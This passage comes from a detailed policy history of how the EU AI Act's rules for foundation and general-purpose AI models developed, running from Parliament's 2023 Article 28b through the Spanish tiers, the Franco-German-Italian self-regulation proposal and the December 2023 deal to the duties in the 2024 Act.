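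The Council's good-faith exclusion for general-purpose systems had much the same problem, because it also made a maker's duties depend on what its customers did. The Commission's rules on shifting responsibility might not have helped either, because they covered changes to high-risk systems, and a customer that stopped reviewing the text would have bought a system that was exempt at the time.

### How the entry left the list

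The entry was gone less than three months after the rapporteurs circulated it. Centre-right MEPs objected that it would classify dozens of harmless activities as high-risk, The European Conservative reported, while supporters of the entry saw it as a way to limit large disinformation campaigns. After extensive feedback from other MEPs, the rapporteurs revised almost all their compromise texts on 24 February, according to the European Business Review.

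By March, more people felt that the Act's method did not suit this technology. *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* (Volpicelli, 2023) reported that lawmakers were rethinking their plan and that two German MEPs had argued for regulating ChatGPT in speeches it had drafted. Those speeches would have been a difficult case for the proposed high-risk entry, because they probably had a human reviewer and certainly had someone accountable for them, but the tool that wrote them had many other users. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, told Thomas Mangin of Agence Europe that classifying AI systems by risk could not really control what they produce. He thought that generative AI needed either a specific approach or a proper place in the Act.

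Companies also lobbied against the high-risk label. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported that OpenAI had pressed for weaker rules while publicly calling for stronger ones. In a white paper for EU officials, OpenAI opposed an amendment that would have classified generative systems such as its own as high-risk. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts*, Google and Microsoft had also argued that strict rules should apply only to companies that explicitly use AI for high-risk purposes.

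Meanwhile, the rapporteurs were writing duties for generative AI that did not depend on Annex III. On 17 April they proposed that makers of generative AI disclose the copyrighted material in their training data, and The Express Tribune reported support from several parties. On 26 April Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported, citing people close to the negotiations, that the rapporteurs had deleted the entry from Annex III. The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List* (2023), dated 8 May, shows that three older amendments (297, 3237 and 3238) would "fall", meaning members would not vote on them, if the committees adopted compromise amendment 10. The committees approved the compromise text on 11 May (Goodwin, 2023), and the full Parliament followed on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

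Parliament probably dropped the proposal mainly because the rapporteurs had found a replacement. Article 28b set out separate duties for foundation models, so Parliament could regulate ChatGPT's maker without calling ChatGPT high-risk. Centre-right members also had their own objections to the proposal, and its wording was hard to apply to a system with many uses. Digital Watch credits OpenAI's lobbying with success, and the result was what the company wanted.

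The replacement, however, placed its duties mainly on the makers of models, so a publisher that posted AI articles unread again had no high-risk duties for them. Later in 2023, a negotiating text from the Council of the European Union brought back human review, this time as an exception to a duty to label AI content.

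## Parliament's duties for foundation models, 2023

In February 2023, while Parliament's draft still had a high-risk entry for unreviewed text, Dragoş Tudorache told Reuters that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth. By the end of April, he and Brando Benifei had agreed with the other political groups on a separate article, 28b, which put duties on the makers of the models. Coulter and Mukherjee report in *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* that a small group of MEPs worked out the deal in 11 days. The work was less hurried than that suggests, because the rapporteurs had presented a first version in mid-March, and a draft of 14 April, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), already contained most of the article.

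Twelve MEPs explained the change in an open letter that month, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They described the Act as a tool for "specific high-risk use-cases" and wanted complementary rules for powerful general-purpose systems that are easily adaptable to many purposes. They were responding to the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause in developing powerful AI, and shared some of its concerns but rejected its more alarmist statements. The signatories came from five political groups, which helps to explain why Tudorache later found agreement easier than expected. MEPs still needed more time and postponed a committee vote planned for 26 April, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT*.

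### Foundation models and general-purpose AI systems

The March version had only one category, general-purpose AI. *Regulators are coming for OpenAI* (Meyer, 2023) reported that the rapporteurs defined it as a system trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. By June, Parliament had given almost the same definition to a new term, the foundation model. It separately defined a general-purpose AI system as one that people can use for, or adapt to, many applications its designers did not specifically have in mind. Both definitions are in the text Parliament adopted on 14 June, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament, 2023).

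Under these definitions, GPT-4 was a foundation model and ChatGPT a general-purpose AI system, while a CV-screening tool built on GPT-4 was a system with a specific purpose. A fault in GPT-4 could affect both products. The recitals justified separate rules partly on the grounds that companies can reuse one foundation model in countless systems but have no control over its development and little power to bargain with its maker. Parliament therefore attached the duties to the foundation model, whereas the Council had attached them to general-purpose systems and so blurred the distinction between model and system. The change came late, and the wording still shows signs of it. The April draft called a foundation model "an AI system", and the June text has "an AI system model", which reads like a hasty correction.

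A recital excluded simpler models that people cannot adapt to a wide range of tasks. A dictation program, which might have counted as general-purpose under the Council's definition, would probably have fallen outside Parliament's. But Parliament put no figures on "broad data" or "at scale", so a small language model trained on a modest collection of web pages could well have qualified.

### The duties on every foundation model

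A provider would have had to comply with Article 28b before putting a model on the market, whether it sold the model alone, built it into a product, offered it online or released it under an open-source licence. Parliament exempted many free and open-source AI components from the Act, but expressly not foundation models. The article had no threshold for computing power or revenue and, unlike France's draft, no exemption for small companies, so three researchers giving away a small language model would have had the same basic duties as OpenAI.

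The provider had to identify the dangers it could reasonably foresee, both to people's health, safety and basic rights and to the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It had to reduce these risks through design and testing, and document those it could not remove. This resembled the risk management that the Act required for high-risk systems, but it was not tied to an intended purpose. The provider of a model used in a CV tool would have had to consider discrimination in hiring even if it never mentioned recruitment in its sales material. The limits of this duty are hard to define, because almost any office use was foreseeable after a few months of ChatGPT.

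Between March and June 2023, Parliament weakened the role of outsiders in assessing foundation models. The March version required external audits, and the April draft required "the involvement of independent experts". The June text listed their involvement only as an example of an appropriate method. The reason, given in a recital, was that expertise in assessing such models was scarce and auditors were still developing their methods. This was true at the time, but the change meant that companies would largely have assessed themselves.

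The provider had to apply appropriate governance measures to any dataset it used, such as checking for unsuitable sources and possible biases. This was achievable for text from the whole internet, unlike the Commission's demand for error-free data in high-risk systems. The duty also rightly applied to the provider, which could correct a bias at its source.

The model also needed "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout its life. Interpretability is how well people can understand why the model produces a given output, and corrigibility is how readily they can correct it. Parliament did not say what level was appropriate. In 2023 nobody could explain in detail why a large language model gave one answer rather than another, so the meaning of this duty would have depended heavily on later technical standards.

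Parliament added a duty on energy after the April draft. Providers had to follow standards for reducing energy use, resource use and waste, but only once those standards existed. They also had to design models so that people could measure and log the models' consumption, apparently without waiting for the standards.

The most useful duty for downstream providers required the model's maker to write extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions, so that companies building on the model could meet their own obligations. The maker also had to keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years. Under Article 28, the vendor of a high-risk system and its suppliers had to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help each supplier would give. Article 28a protected small companies and start-ups from unfair terms in such contracts. For example,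 if a large supplier had imposed a clause excluding its liability for gross negligence, the clause would not have bound the vendor.

The April draft required a maker that offered its model online to keep cooperating with a downstream provider for as long as the provider used the service, unless the maker gave the provider enough to manage alone. The adopted text weakened this protection by including it only in a non-binding recital.

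Finally, the provider had to set up a quality management system, with some freedom to experiment, and register the model in an EU database. The April draft required the entry to include the data sources, the computing power and training time, benchmark results, and the reasons the provider could not mitigate any remaining risks.

A recital stated that these duties did not make foundation models high-risk. Their makers did not need a CE mark or the conformity assessment that comes with it, and did not have to design for human oversight. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who took part in the negotiations, called the result "innovation-friendly" for this reason. Digital Watch's *EU Parliament finalises text of AI Act ahead of key committee vote* reports a maximum fine of €10 million or 2 per cent of annual turnover. This was half of what the Commission had proposed for most breaches.

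Parliament dropped another duty that had been in the April draft, which would have required makers to carry out "know your business customer" checks on random samples of the companies using their models and record both the intended and the actual uses. Before getting access, a customer would have had to provide an identity document and promise to obey EU law. Under both the Council's good-faith exclusion and the high-risk entry for text, a maker's duties depended on customers it knew little about. The checks would have addressed this problem for models sold online, but they would have been impossible for an open model that anyone can download. A maker that sampled its customers might have discovered that a news site was publishing thousands of articles without anyone reading them first.

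### Extra duties for generative models

Article 28b had a further paragraph for foundation models used in systems "specifically intended to generate" complex text, images, audio or video. The April draft covered content that these systems produced "autonomously or on the basis of limited human input", which was almost the wording of the abandoned high-risk entry. In June, Parliament changed this wording to "with varying levels of autonomy", so the paragraph applied regardless of how much human input the content involved or whether a person reviewed it.

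The paragraph also covered companies that "specialise" a foundation model into a generative system. A publisher that adapted a model to write news articles would probably have been covered, even if an editor read every article. Parliament did not say whether a company could specialise a model just by writing instructions for it or had to train it further.

Providers of either kind had to comply with Article 52(1), the Commission's disclosure rule for systems that interact with people. A recital set a wider aim, that generative models should make clear that an AI produced the content. Article 52(1) did not quite achieve this. Unlike someone chatting with ChatGPT, someone reading an AI-written article on a news site may not be interacting with an AI system, so the rule could have missed the readers most likely to be mistaken about who wrote the text.

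They also had to train and design the model with adequate safeguards against content that breaches EU law, in line with the state of the art and without harming freedom of expression. The April draft had referred to "illegal content" in general. The change matters for text because defamation is mainly a matter of national law. If a model generated a false criminal record for a local politician, the output might have broken the law of the politician's country without being covered by this duty.

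The last of these duties was to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the use of copyrighted training data. Coulter and Mukherjee report that Axel Voss had wanted companies to ask rights holders for permission first, but the other negotiators rejected this as too restrictive. Even a summary would have been difficult to write. Copyright protects most writing automatically, with no register to consult, so a company that trains on web pages cannot easily tell which texts are protected. The final Act also includes a duty to summarise training data, but it is worded differently.

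### Stanford's grades, June 2023

The day after the vote, four researchers at Stanford University published grades for ten model makers in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023). They counted 22 requirements for foundation models in Parliament's text and chose the 12 that they could judge from public information. Three of the 12 concerned data, two computing resources, four the model itself and three its deployment. The researchers wrote a scale from 0 to 4 for each requirement, for a maximum total of 48. The two lead authors graded every company independently and agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa was 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). All four then settled the final scores together.

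BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face and the BigScience project, scored highest, with 36 points. Tech Brew (2023) reported that Google's PaLM 2 got 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 got 25 and Meta's LLaMA got 21. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic each scored below 25 per cent, or fewer than 12 points.

Most companies did badly on copyright, energy use, risk mitigation and testing. None of the ten explained why it could not mitigate the risks that remained. Klyman was most worried by the silence about safety measures, telling Axios that "we cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are" (*Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds*, 2023). The open models scored well on disclosing data and computing resources, with EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX getting 19 of 20 points. The closed models did better on deployment, where PaLM 2 got 11 of 12, because a company that keeps a model on its own servers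 can monitor how people use it.

The grades were based on public documents, so a developer that tested its model thoroughly but kept the results private would have scored as badly as one that never tested it. Much of the documentation required by Article 28b was meant for authorities and downstream providers, so a company could have met some of the duties without publishing anything. But the researchers had to leave out several of the most substantive requirements because too little information was public, and they warned that full compliance would be harder than the scores suggested. They also set their own scales, since Parliament had not defined what counted as enough.

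The researchers concluded that compliance was feasible. A company that matched the higher of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement would have had 42 points. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the combined score takes its marks for openness from one company and some of its marks for control over deployment from the other, and openness and control partly conflict. It does show that companies could have published much more about their data and training. OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training data from its report on the model, citing competition and safety.

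The researchers also took part in the debate, and in the following months they "extensively engaged with EU legislators", according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024). They have pointed out that the scores describe only June 2023, and that both the law and the companies' practices have changed considerably since then.

### Rules on the model or rules on its uses

Academics had been arguing since the winter about whether the law should regulate models at all. In *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023), Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos argued that the Act's risk classes could not work for generative AI, because its makers do not build it for any particular context and people use it on an enormous scale. The same chatbot can be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in the next, so neither labelling it high-risk nor leaving it unlabelled fits. They proposed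 a separate general risk category for such systems, based on the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to regularly look for systemic risks and reduce them.

Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer took nearly the opposite view in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), arguing that the law should mostly regulate concrete high-risk applications rather than the pre-trained model. A maker that has to manage the risks of every possible use must prepare for thousands of situations, most of which will never arise, and only a large company can afford to. On their view, a company that turns a language model into a hiring tool should manage the risks of hiring, with the maker's help.

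They still proposed some minimum standards for all large generative models, accepted that rules against discrimination might apply to developers, and wanted to extend content-moderation rules from the Digital Services Act, such as procedures for reporting illegal content. They disagreed with Parliament mainly about the open-ended duty to manage foreseeable risks, and their objection had merit. Parliament could have listed particular dangers for makers to test for, so that makers would not have to guess at every use.

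But rules that cover only applications would miss harms that arise without one. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a fraud is using the model maker's own product, so no downstream provider is involved. Procedures for reporting illegal content do not help much either, because nobody else sees the conversation.

The AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, argued most directly against exempting the makers. More than 50 experts and institutions supported its April 2023 policy brief, *General Purpose AI Poses Serious Risks, Should Not Be Excluded From the EU's AI Act*. They hoped that wider EU rules would "set the regulatory tone" globally, according to motoring.co.za's *AI experts urge E.U. to tighten the reins on tools like ChatGPT* (2023). The brief argued that many harms arise when makers choose training data and design the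 model, before any customer is involved, so the law had to cover the whole process. It also opposed letting makers escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer, which was roughly what the Council's good-faith exclusion allowed.

Article 28b met both demands, since it applied during development and companies could not use their terms of use to avoid it. It met a third demand less fully, that regulators should not rely on narrow tests that companies can treat as a formality. The article did not make outside experts compulsory, so much would have depended on how seriously each company examined its own model.

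It was possible to support duties on models without fearing that AI would cause human extinction. AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that investigates automated decision-making, called talk of extinction "a red herring" that distracted from the harm people were already suffering, but it still wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI.

### European companies and open-source developers

On 30 June 2023, more than 150 executives from companies including Siemens, Airbus, Renault and Heineken published an open letter opposing Parliament's text. They objected that it would heavily regulate foundation models regardless of their use. They warned that the costs and the risk of liability would drive innovative companies and investors out of Europe. They wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the details to a specialised body that could adapt them as the technology changed.

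Tudorache replied that the signatories could not have read the text carefully. He argued that it already provided what they were asking for, including standards written with industry and a light regime based on transparency. His answer was a little too dismissive, since Article 28b required companies to do a good deal more than be transparent. The law firm Fieldfisher described the result as "extremely extensive documentation obligations". But Parliament had addressed the objection that industry raised most often in the spring. DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, had warned that classing all general-purpose AI as high-risk would be disproportionate, and Parliament had not done so.

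The letter's demand for broad principles is also odd, because terms in Article 28b such as "appropriate levels" were already little more than broad principles. A company could reasonably have complained that it did not know what such terms would require. Most of the industrial signatories were more likely to buy foundation models than to make them. A carmaker that builds a supplier's model into a vehicle would have benefited from the documentation that Article 28b required of the supplier.

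Open-source developers had a stronger case. In July 2023, GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Creative Commons, LAION and Open Future published *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They welcomed Parliament's attempt to protect open-source components but asked for foundation model requirements proportionate to how people develop and use the models. A volunteer group that publishes a model for research has no legal department, and a formal quality management system makes little sense for contributors who may never meet.

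The Stanford grades support part of this argument. BLOOM and GPT-NeoX scored well on openness about data and computing, so their makers could probably have managed that part of the documentation. The makers had more trouble with duties that assume control over a model after its release. Parliament had removed the hardest of these when it dropped the customer checks, but its text still required open-source developers to achieve appropriate safety "throughout its lifecycle" for a model that others could copy and change.

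A lighter regime for all open models would have let a large company avoid most of the duties by releasing a very capable model for free. Bommasani and colleagues suggested distinguishing providers by influence instead. They wanted companies to disclose how people use their models, but thought policymakers might apply this requirement only to the most influential providers, as the Digital Services Act applies some duties only to the largest platforms.

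Parliament's adopted text defined "large training runs" as the production of powerful models with computing resources "above a very high threshold", but no duty in Article 28b depended on the term. The April draft required the planned AI Office to set the threshold, keep a record of such runs and report each year on the development of foundation models. When the trilogue turned to foundation models in the autumn, computing power became a way to decide which models should have heavier duties.

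## The autumn 2023 negotiations: tiers, self-regulation and the deal

Negotiators from Parliament and the Council first met on 14 June 2023, right after Parliament's vote. The Council wanted duties for general-purpose systems that might serve a high-risk use, while Parliament wanted duties for every foundation model. Spain took over the Council presidency in July and had little time to reconcile the two positions, because European elections were due the following June. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, put the practical deadline for a deal at around February 2024. Spain proposed sorting models into tiers, and Parliament seemed ready to accept this, but France, Germany and Italy then opposed binding rules on models. The negotiators settled the dispute in an overnight session on 6 and 7 December.

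### The Spanish tiers

On 17 October, the presidency described its plan to the national ambassadors in a note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The note contained "potential landing zones" for a deal but no legal wording on models. Every maker of a foundation model would have light duties, with heavier duties for "very capable" foundation models and, separately, for general-purpose systems with a very large number of users.

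Under the light duties, a maker had to document its model and training process and evaluate the model by standardised methods before release. The documentation had to include the results of internal red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail or cause harm. After release, the maker had to give downstream providers information and let them test the model. This was much less than Parliament had asked for in Article 28b, which would have made every maker manage foreseeable risks and run a quality management system.

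Spain's plan also required the maker of a very capable model to assess and reduce risks, including systemic ones such as danger to public health or mass disinformation. Outsiders vetted by the planned AI Office would regularly red-team the model, and the Office would receive the results. Independent auditors or researchers would check whether the maker was meeting its transparency duties. The plan was stricter on outside experts than Parliament's June text, which had made them optional because there were so few.

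The presidency treated widely used systems separately because wide use can make a system risky even if its model is unremarkable. It suggested a threshold of 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users, figures the EU's Digital Markets Act also uses to identify the most powerful online platforms. Providers of such systems would have needed outside red-teaming and a system for reducing risks, though they could have asked for an exemption.

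The plan also tightened the Council's good-faith exclusion, which might have let a provider escape its duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms. Providers of general-purpose systems would have had to state whether customers could use the systems for high-risk purposes, and those that excluded such uses would have had to detect and prevent them. For example, a chatbot's maker that forbade employers to rank CVs with it would also have had to detect and prevent that use.

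The AI Office, a new body inside the Commission, would enforce the rules on models and widely used systems across the EU. It could demand documents, organise audits and, as a last resort, suspend a model. National authorities would continue to supervise other AI systems.

### How to measure a very capable model

The presidency defined very capable models as those that could do more than the best models of the time and whose abilities "may not yet be fully understood". It acknowledged that no tools existed to predict or measure such capabilities, and proposed using the amount of computation in training as a proxy. This computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps. Training a larger model on more data takes more operations, and such models had generally been more capable. A company can also estimate the computation before training begins, when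 it cannot yet test the model's abilities.

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the December deal, credits a research centre for AI governance with suggesting this kind of rule. It also cites a prominent July 2023 paper that gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a possible threshold.

The Spanish note gave no figure for the threshold. The presidency wanted it to match the best models expected in 2024 and 2025, so that it would catch the most advanced models when the Act took effect. A model that reached the threshold would only be presumed to be very capable. Its maker would have to notify the AI Office but could try to show that it was not. In exceptional cases, the Office could also classify a model below the threshold as very capable, for instance after a warning from scientists.

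The presidency also mentioned two other measures, the amount of training data and the number of high-risk applications built on a model. The number of applications would have been a fairly direct measure of how many people a fault could affect, but the Office could have counted them only after vendors had built and registered their products.

The negotiators discussed these ideas on 24 October. According to a later Council note, they reached no agreement on models that day, although Kohn and van Neerven thought a deal on tiers looked likely. Parliament and the Council still disagreed about who should define the top tier. In a draft of 5 November, the presidency left the definition to the Commission, which would have had 18 months from the Act's entry into force to produce it. Parliament wanted the definition in the Act itself. It had reason to insist, because the Council's general approach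 had already left the content of its main duties to the Commission.

### France, Germany and Italy reject binding rules

At a technical meeting on 9 November, representatives of several governments opposed any regulation of foundation models. Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. France and Germany led the opposition, with support from Italy. The three governments explained their position later that month in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023).

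The three governments argued that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", much as BusinessEurope and the US government had a year earlier. They therefore accepted that the Act could regulate general-purpose systems, but they rejected "un-tested norms" for the models inside them. Instead, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", based on principles the G7 countries were developing and on the voluntary codes in Article 69 of the Commission's draft.

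The mandatory element was a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and limits, which every developer would have to make available. The governments gave some examples of what it might contain:

- the number of parameters, which are the values a model learns in training
- the intended use and possible limitations
- the results of studies on bias
- red-teaming to assess security

A governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would publish suspected violations. There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could introduce them after a further impact assessment if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct this during an observation period. The paper did not say how long that period would last.

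"Mandatory" meant rather little without an immediate penalty. A developer that left its bias results off the model card would have risked bad publicity and perhaps a sanction some years later. OpenAI had already shown with GPT-4 that a company could withhold its training data and still attract many customers.

The three governments wanted to reduce burdens on companies so that European developers could compete. France had high hopes for Mistral, a Paris start-up that raised €105 million four weeks after its founding, and Germany for Aleph Alpha, which had recently announced $500 million in funding. Both companies feared that regulation would put them at a disadvantage against American and Chinese competitors. *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, describes how Cédric O, a former French digital minister who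 had become an adviser to Mistral, helped to organise the open letter that more than 150 executives signed in June. He wrote that Parliament's rules in effect prohibited European large language models.

The governments' opposition to a "two-tier approach" is harder to explain, because the heavier duties would have fallen mainly on American companies. Corporate Europe Observatory cites an estimate by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, that the top tier would include about ten providers, among them Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Mistral had 18 employees and had released only a small model. But a start-up that hopes to catch up with OpenAI hopes to build a model that would cross the threshold, and its investors will consider the rules it would then face. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, doubted that European start-ups would build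 such models and expected European companies to build applications on American ones.

The American companies wanted different things. In a position paper dated 13 October, Microsoft asked that the Act cover only the most capable foundation models. The press did not report the Spanish tiers until 17 October, so Microsoft apparently knew of them in advance. A few days after Microsoft's paper, Google asked negotiators to reject the special tier for advanced models, and compared the proposed rules to inspecting how a car is made instead of crash-testing it. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 of them with industry. The count indicates how much access companies had, but not how far the meetings changed anyone's mind. In November the more effective pressure probably came from the French and German governments, since Spain could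 hardly conclude a deal that the EU's three largest countries opposed.

### The case for binding rules

Parliament insisted on rules for models in the Act itself. Researchers, think tanks and civil society groups supported the Spanish approach in an open letter, arguing that placing duties on developers would protect the public and help smaller companies. The point about smaller companies mattered because the three governments also claimed to be defending European business, and far more European companies buy models than make them.

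The vendor of a CV-screening tool might have learned from a model card how large the model was and what it was for. But the governments' examples did not include training data, even though the vendor would still have had to meet the Act's requirements on it.

Philipp Hacker, who had argued earlier that the law should mostly regulate applications, made a similar case for model rules just after the deal. His *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023) said that excluding models shifts the burden to downstream providers, and that it is better to correct a fault once in the model than a thousand times in products. He considered the model's maker the least-cost avoider, which is what lawyers and economists call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply.

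He also cited a study by The Future Society, which estimated that compliance would cost about 1 per cent of the development budget for fairly advanced models such as ChatGPT and Bard. He thought Mistral and Aleph Alpha could afford this. The figure is a forecast made before anyone had written the detailed standards, and the same paperwork may take up a larger share of the budget for a cheaper model. Still, the three governments' paper contained no estimate of its own to support the claim that binding rules would hold Europe back.

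The governments had a stronger argument about untested norms. Even the Spanish presidency acknowledged that understanding of systemic risks and the tools to address them was still developing. That is a good reason to put technical details in a code that experts can revise quickly, but a weaker one for going without penalties, especially for duties as simple as telling customers what a model can do.

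### The Commission's compromise

On 19 November the Commission circulated a text that combined the two approaches. According to Kohn and van Neerven, it kept the tiers but weakened the duties. It also replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", the term in the final Act. The model cards it proposed for all general-purpose models came from the three governments' paper. Further monitoring duties would apply to models with systemic risk, which the Commission would at first identify by computing power. Codes of practice would explain how to comply, but the text did not mention sanctions.

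| Position | Who is covered | Duties | Threshold | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's Article 28b, June | All foundation models, with additions for generative ones | Risk management, data governance, documentation, quality management and registration | None | National authorities, with fines of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of turnover |
| Spanish tiers, October | All foundation models, very capable models, and widely used general-purpose systems | Documentation and evaluation for all models; outside red-teaming and risk reduction for very capable models and widely used systems | Computing power for models, with no figure yet; 10,000 business users or 45 million end users for systems | AI Office, with audits and power to suspend a model |
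| Three-country paper, November | All foundation models, in a single tier | A model card and a code of conduct | None | Possible governance body, with no sanctions at first |
| Commission's compromise, November | All general-purpose models, with additions for systemic risk | Model cards for all; extra monitoring for systemic risk | Computing power at first | Codes of practice, with no mention of sanctions |

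The text became the basis for the talks. But negotiators made no progress on models at a meeting on 27 November, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

The next day the Council presidency sent the ambassadors a much more detailed version and assured them that it contained "only very limited obligations". The new text no longer required outside red-teaming or independent audits. It presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP, and that it had a significant impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. In October the user threshold had applied to systems rather than models.

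The November text was stricter on enforcement than the three governments wanted. It would have let the Commission order a maker to reduce a systemic risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines up to a percentage of worldwide turnover that was not yet set ("[X]%"). It would also have let downstream providers lodge complaints against their suppliers, so the vendor of the CV tool could have complained if a large company refused to answer its questions.

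A maker could show compliance by following a code of practice that the Commission had approved, or by other adequate means, including self-regulation. This was evidently meant to appeal to France, but the French still insisted on "regulated self-regulation" when the ambassadors met on 1 December. Table.Media reported that other countries were somewhat more flexible and that Spain was confident of winning back all three.

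### The session of 6 to 8 December

The final session began at 3 pm on Wednesday 6 December and paused at 1 pm the next day. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on general-purpose models in those 22 hours. They spent most of the remaining time on biometric surveillance and other banned practices, and finished shortly before midnight on Friday. Breton (2023), in *Statement by Commissioner Breton*, put the total at 37 hours.

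Their working text on models, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), is dated 6 December and shows signs of haste. One article still refers to a test the drafters had deleted, and the document contains two versions of the exemption for open-source models.

All makers would have to keep technical documentation, inform downstream providers, adopt a policy to respect copyright and publish a summary of their training content. The information for downstream providers had to cover the type and origin of the training data, so the vendor of the CV tool would get at least part of what it needed. Makers of models with systemic risk would also have to:

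- evaluate the model and conduct adversarial testing, which is another name for red-teaming
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against cyberattacks
- report its energy consumption

The negotiators moved the duty to mark AI-generated content to Article 52, where the Act's other transparency rules were.

The most consequential change from the November text was the cut in the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that negotiators had considered figures as low as 10^21. The presumption would probably have covered no model then on sale if the threshold had stayed at 10^26. By Hacker's count, the lower threshold brought in GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two others. He thought 10^25 was still too high and wanted 10^24, which would have added GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard.

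The EU's lower threshold also affected European companies. The United States had chosen 10^26 for its own reporting rules in October. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark 2024) that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but that many had spent more than $10 million. He guessed that Mistral's newest model was already above the EU's threshold, and he expected the EU to end up regulating more companies than it had planned. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months.

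The number of business users no longer triggered the heavier duties automatically, but became one of several criteria the Commission could weigh when deciding whether to designate a model. A smaller model used in thousands of European products could therefore remain in the lower tier unless the Commission designated it, even though a fault in it might affect more people than a fault in a larger model with few customers.

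### What each side gave up

Mangin concluded after the deal that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. This is true of the main dispute in November, since the duties were binding and a company could be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaching them. But Parliament had wanted risk management for every foundation model and got it only for the few with systemic risk. It also gave up the general duties on quality management and registration, and the safeguards against illegal content for generative models. Hacker called the minimum standards "extremely toothless" because they required neither cybersecurity nor safety testing of most models. A day earlier, Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* had given a better summary, describing the provisional agreement as close to the Commission's compromise.

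France, Germany and Italy failed to replace the law with codes of conduct and had to accept two tiers. They did get codes of practice as a way to show compliance, though the Commission could issue binding rules if no adequate code was ready in time. They also got light duties for models below the threshold, and even lighter ones for open-source models. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relays a report that developers who published their models' parameters would be exempt from most of the rules. They would still need a copyright policy and a training summary, and the exemption would not cover the duties for models with systemic risk. This suited Mistral, which had released its first model for free download in September.

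The Council also gave up some control over later changes. Member states had wanted the Commission to adjust the threshold through implementing acts, on which a committee of national officials votes. The December text instead provided for delegated acts, which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, so Parliament had the same power as the Council to block a new threshold.

Negotiators dropped Spain's separate rules for widely used systems and the Council's plan to apply adapted high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. That plan was still in the presidency's text of 28 November. Without it, the maker of a general chatbot would not have high-risk duties merely because an employer could use the chatbot to rank job applicants.

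## What the 2024 Act requires of model providers

The December 2023 deal became Chapter V of the AI Act, which has applied to makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Every maker must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Most must also document the model and provide information about it to the companies that build on it. Only makers of models with systemic risk must look for dangers and reduce them. The company that turns a model into a product is mostly responsible for what the product does.

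### Which models the Act covers

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can become part of many different systems. *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces this definition alongside the duties. The definition applies whether the maker sells access online or offers the model as a download. It excludes models still in research or prototyping until their makers release them.

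The definition contains no figures, but recital 98 suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters should count if its maker trained it on a large amount of data without human labels. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) repeats that figure. The threshold is low, since an ordinary laptop can run a model of that size. A dictation program would probably fall outside the definition whatever its size, as under Parliament's definition. According to the Commission's document, the rules also cover models that a company builds into its own products, so OpenAI can't avoid them for a model by offering it only through ChatGPT.

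### The duties on every provider

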